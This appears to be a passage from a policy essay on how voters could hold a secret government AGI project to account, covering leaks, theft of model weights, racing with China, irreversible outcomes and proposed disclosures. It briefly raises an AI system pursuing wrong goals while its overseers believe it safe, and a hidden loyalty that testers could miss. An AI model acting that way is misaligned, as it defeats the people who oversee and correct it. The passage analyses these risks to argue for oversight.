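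Deeks also suggests that AI may weaken leaks as a check on the government. One likely reason is that automated research needs fewer people. If each insider again has a 1 percent chance of talking before the election, as in the earlier example, the chance of exposure is about 95 percent with 300 researchers. If AI does most of the work and only 30 people know, the chance falls to about 26 percent, even though each person is as likely to talk as before.

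### Theft and racing

A trained AI model is easier to steal than a bomb. It consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computers can run the model, and its owner cannot get the copy back. Harris and Harris say that people inside AI companies told them foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If an American project built a superintelligence and China copied its weights, China would have the superintelligence without having to develop it.

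The risk of theft is a strong reason to hide the weights, the training methods and the security arrangements. A thief would gain little from knowing that the project exists, who runs it or what rules they follow, so the risk is a poor reason to hide those facts.

Another worry is that publicity would make rivals race harder, but if Harris and Harris are right, hiding the project from American voters would not slow China down. They think China would know about the project from the start, so they expect it to speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American project.

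Kokotajlo once thought that openness would cause a reckless race, but he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway. In the AI Futures Project essay, he expects the Chinese government to learn about a secret American project even if the American public does not, much as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. His main concern is that a few dozen people would have to decide in a hurry whether the system was safe, and would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak. He thinks the most likely outcome is a system that pursues the wrong goals while the people in charge believe it is safe.

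He also explains why telling the president might not be much of a check. If the project's leaders hid it from the White House, an employee could warn the president, who might stop it. But if the president had already approved it, the same warning would look like treason. Justice Department lawyers did get Bush to change the surveillance he had authorized, but only by threatening to resign.

Kokotajlo wants companies to report their best systems' scores on capability tests, publish their arguments that those systems are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use them under close monitoring. He estimates that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking for danger. He does not want the companies to publish the systems' weights.

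The number is a guess, and publication would have drawbacks, which he partly concedes. China may have good spies, but smaller states and competing companies would learn things they could not easily have stolen. A competitor can learn from a test score that an approach works and is worth paying for. His argument is therefore more convincing for disclosing a project's existence and safety rules than for disclosing detailed measurements of what its best system can do. Independent experts could publish general conclusions about those measurements, as they could for the classified benchmarks in the review framework.

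### Results that nobody can undo

Ferejohn's voters can recover from a bad result because someone else can always do better in another term. The atomic bomb already strained this model, since the voters of 1946 could not reverse the decision to use it, and an AGI project could strain it further. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that people might never regain control of a system more powerful than themselves, so the usual method of building something, finding the faults and correcting them may not work.

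Voters would also learn little from a good result about how careful the officials had been. Suppose that half of all officials would run the project carefully, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and half would run it recklessly, with a 10 percent chance. If there is no catastrophe, the chance that the official was careful is 0.495 ÷ (0.495 + 0.45), or about 52 percent, up from 50 percent before the project. After a catastrophe, voters could be much surer that the official had been reckless, but it might be too late to matter.

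If the project lets officials avoid a fair election, the threat of losing office would not deter those who planned to use AI to stay in power. They could ignore r, the electoral penalty in the earlier inequality. Most officials would presumably not attempt something this extreme.

Even if everyone behaves well and the project is completely open, its decisive phase could fall between elections, leaving voters no say while it happens. The United States holds national elections every two years. If the decisive phase lasted one year and was equally likely to begin at any time, there would be a 50 percent chance that no national election fell within it and a 75 percent chance that no presidential election did. On the schedule in Situational Awareness, the project begins by 2028 and produces superintelligence by 2030, so the November 2028 presidential election could be the last one before superintelligence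 exists.

Advocates can fairly reply that failing to build the system might also be irreversible. Harris and Harris consider superintelligence under the Chinese leader Xi Jinping the most dangerous possible concentration of power, and no American election could remove him. This may be a good reason to start a project, but it does not help later voters correct one that goes wrong.

Many of a project's results would be reversible. Congress could end a wasteful contract, replace a bad manager or restrict a product that harmed people. Retrospective voting could work reasonably well for these results. For irreversible decisions, voters would have to judge the rules and the decision-makers beforehand, which they can do only if officials disclose both.

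### What officials could publish

The government could announce the project's existence and total cost without revealing how any model works. It already publishes totals for intelligence spending. Officials long resisted doing so, but since 2007 the law has required the director of national intelligence to disclose how much Congress appropriated for the national intelligence program each year. Together with the separate military intelligence budget, that came to $106.3 billion in fiscal year 2024, up from $99.6 billion the year before.

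These totals do not show what the money bought or how the agencies divided it. Americans saw a detailed breakdown for 2013 only because Snowden leaked it. A secret AI project that cost $5 billion a year could fit inside the increase between 2023 and 2024, but one that cost $300 billion could not unless private investors paid for most of it. A useful figure for an AGI project would therefore have to include private money. The intelligence total also comes late for voters, since it is due by the end of October, only days before the vote in an election year, and covers the fiscal year that has just ended.

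Knowing the project's governing rules would be more useful to voters than knowing its cost. The rule that only the president can order a nuclear launch, for example, is public, although the war plans are secret. As Gibbons notes, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with this rule, and members of Congress have proposed legislation to limit the president's authority. An AGI project could likewise publish who may give the system orders, how many people must agree to a major decision, who can stop the training, and whether the system should refuse an illegal order from the president.

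Officials could also publish how much risk they would accept. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American nuclear regulators require designers to show that a large-scale core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate the danger from advanced AI so precisely. But if a project's leaders thought a 5 percent chance of catastrophe was worth taking, voters could disagree without seeing any technical secrets.

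Published rules would not prove that the system followed them, and reading them would not reveal a secret loyalty that even testers could miss. The government would need independent inspectors with access to the system, and even they might not be able to tell whether it followed the rules. Still, a public rule would help an employee who saw someone break it, because the employee could report a specific violation instead of a general worry. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which could be hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk. She suggests that a reasonable belief should be enough.

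A named official should be responsible for the whole project. Deeks describes how Volvo promised to accept responsibility for accidents its self-driving cars caused, so no one had to work out which engineer was at fault. The official could make the same promise about the project's AI. Voters could not remove an appointed official, just as they could not remove Clapper. But senators' confirmation votes would be public, and the president would have to decide whether to dismiss the official after a failure.

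*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a March 2026 lecture in which Deeks proposed that Congress require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI in national security, using the law on covert action as one model. This would make it clear inside the government who was responsible. But presidents approve covert actions in secret, so voters would learn little unless officials also published the number and general purposes of these approvals. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers a board of technical experts whose approval the project would need before taking dangerous steps. A board could probably judge the risks better than a president, but the president could then blame the experts.

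Voters could tell from a regular count of accidents whether the project was having trouble. The annual surveillance statistics, which the director of national intelligence began publishing in 2014, are a useful precedent. They show that the number of people and groups the government targeted under Section 702 more than tripled, from about 89,000 in 2013 to nearly 300,000 in 2024, a figure Patel cites. The statistics leave out how many Americans' messages the NSA collected in the process, which is what many critics most want to know.

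Accurate counts can also mislead. In its public report for 2012, the Justice Department said it had made 212 applications to the surveillance court for business records. Readers could not have guessed from that number that a few of the applications covered nearly every phone call in the country. A count of AI accidents could similarly hide a disaster among minor faults, so it would have to separate accidents by severity. The project's leaders should not decide which events to count, because they would have a reason to leave some out. A low count might also mean that nobody had looked hard for accidents.

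Patel doubts that agencies will volunteer much. Deeks calls for "radical transparency" about how the government intends to use AI, and Patel replies that the resulting explanations could be boilerplate. She also thinks that congressional reporting rules designed for separate operations fit AI badly, since an AI system may run all day and influence thousands of decisions. But she finds some hope in the surveillance court's opinions. Congress required officials to review important opinions and look for what they could safely release, which they had little reason to do before. The public then learned a good deal about programs that the government had long hidden.

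Fixed release dates would stop officials from choosing when to disclose bad news. Under the usual American rules, most classified records of lasting historical value become public after 25 years unless an agency gets an exemption, and nuclear weapons secrets can stay classified indefinitely. At least six presidential elections take place in 25 years. Voters would need a report on the project's cost, rules and number of accidents by, say, 1 September of every election year, which would give them two months to question the candidates. Because the report would have to count every accident, officials who considered hiding one would know that it was more likely to be exposed before the vote, even without a leak. They could still postpone a dangerous test until after the election, so the report should also list the major decisions they expected to make in the following two years.
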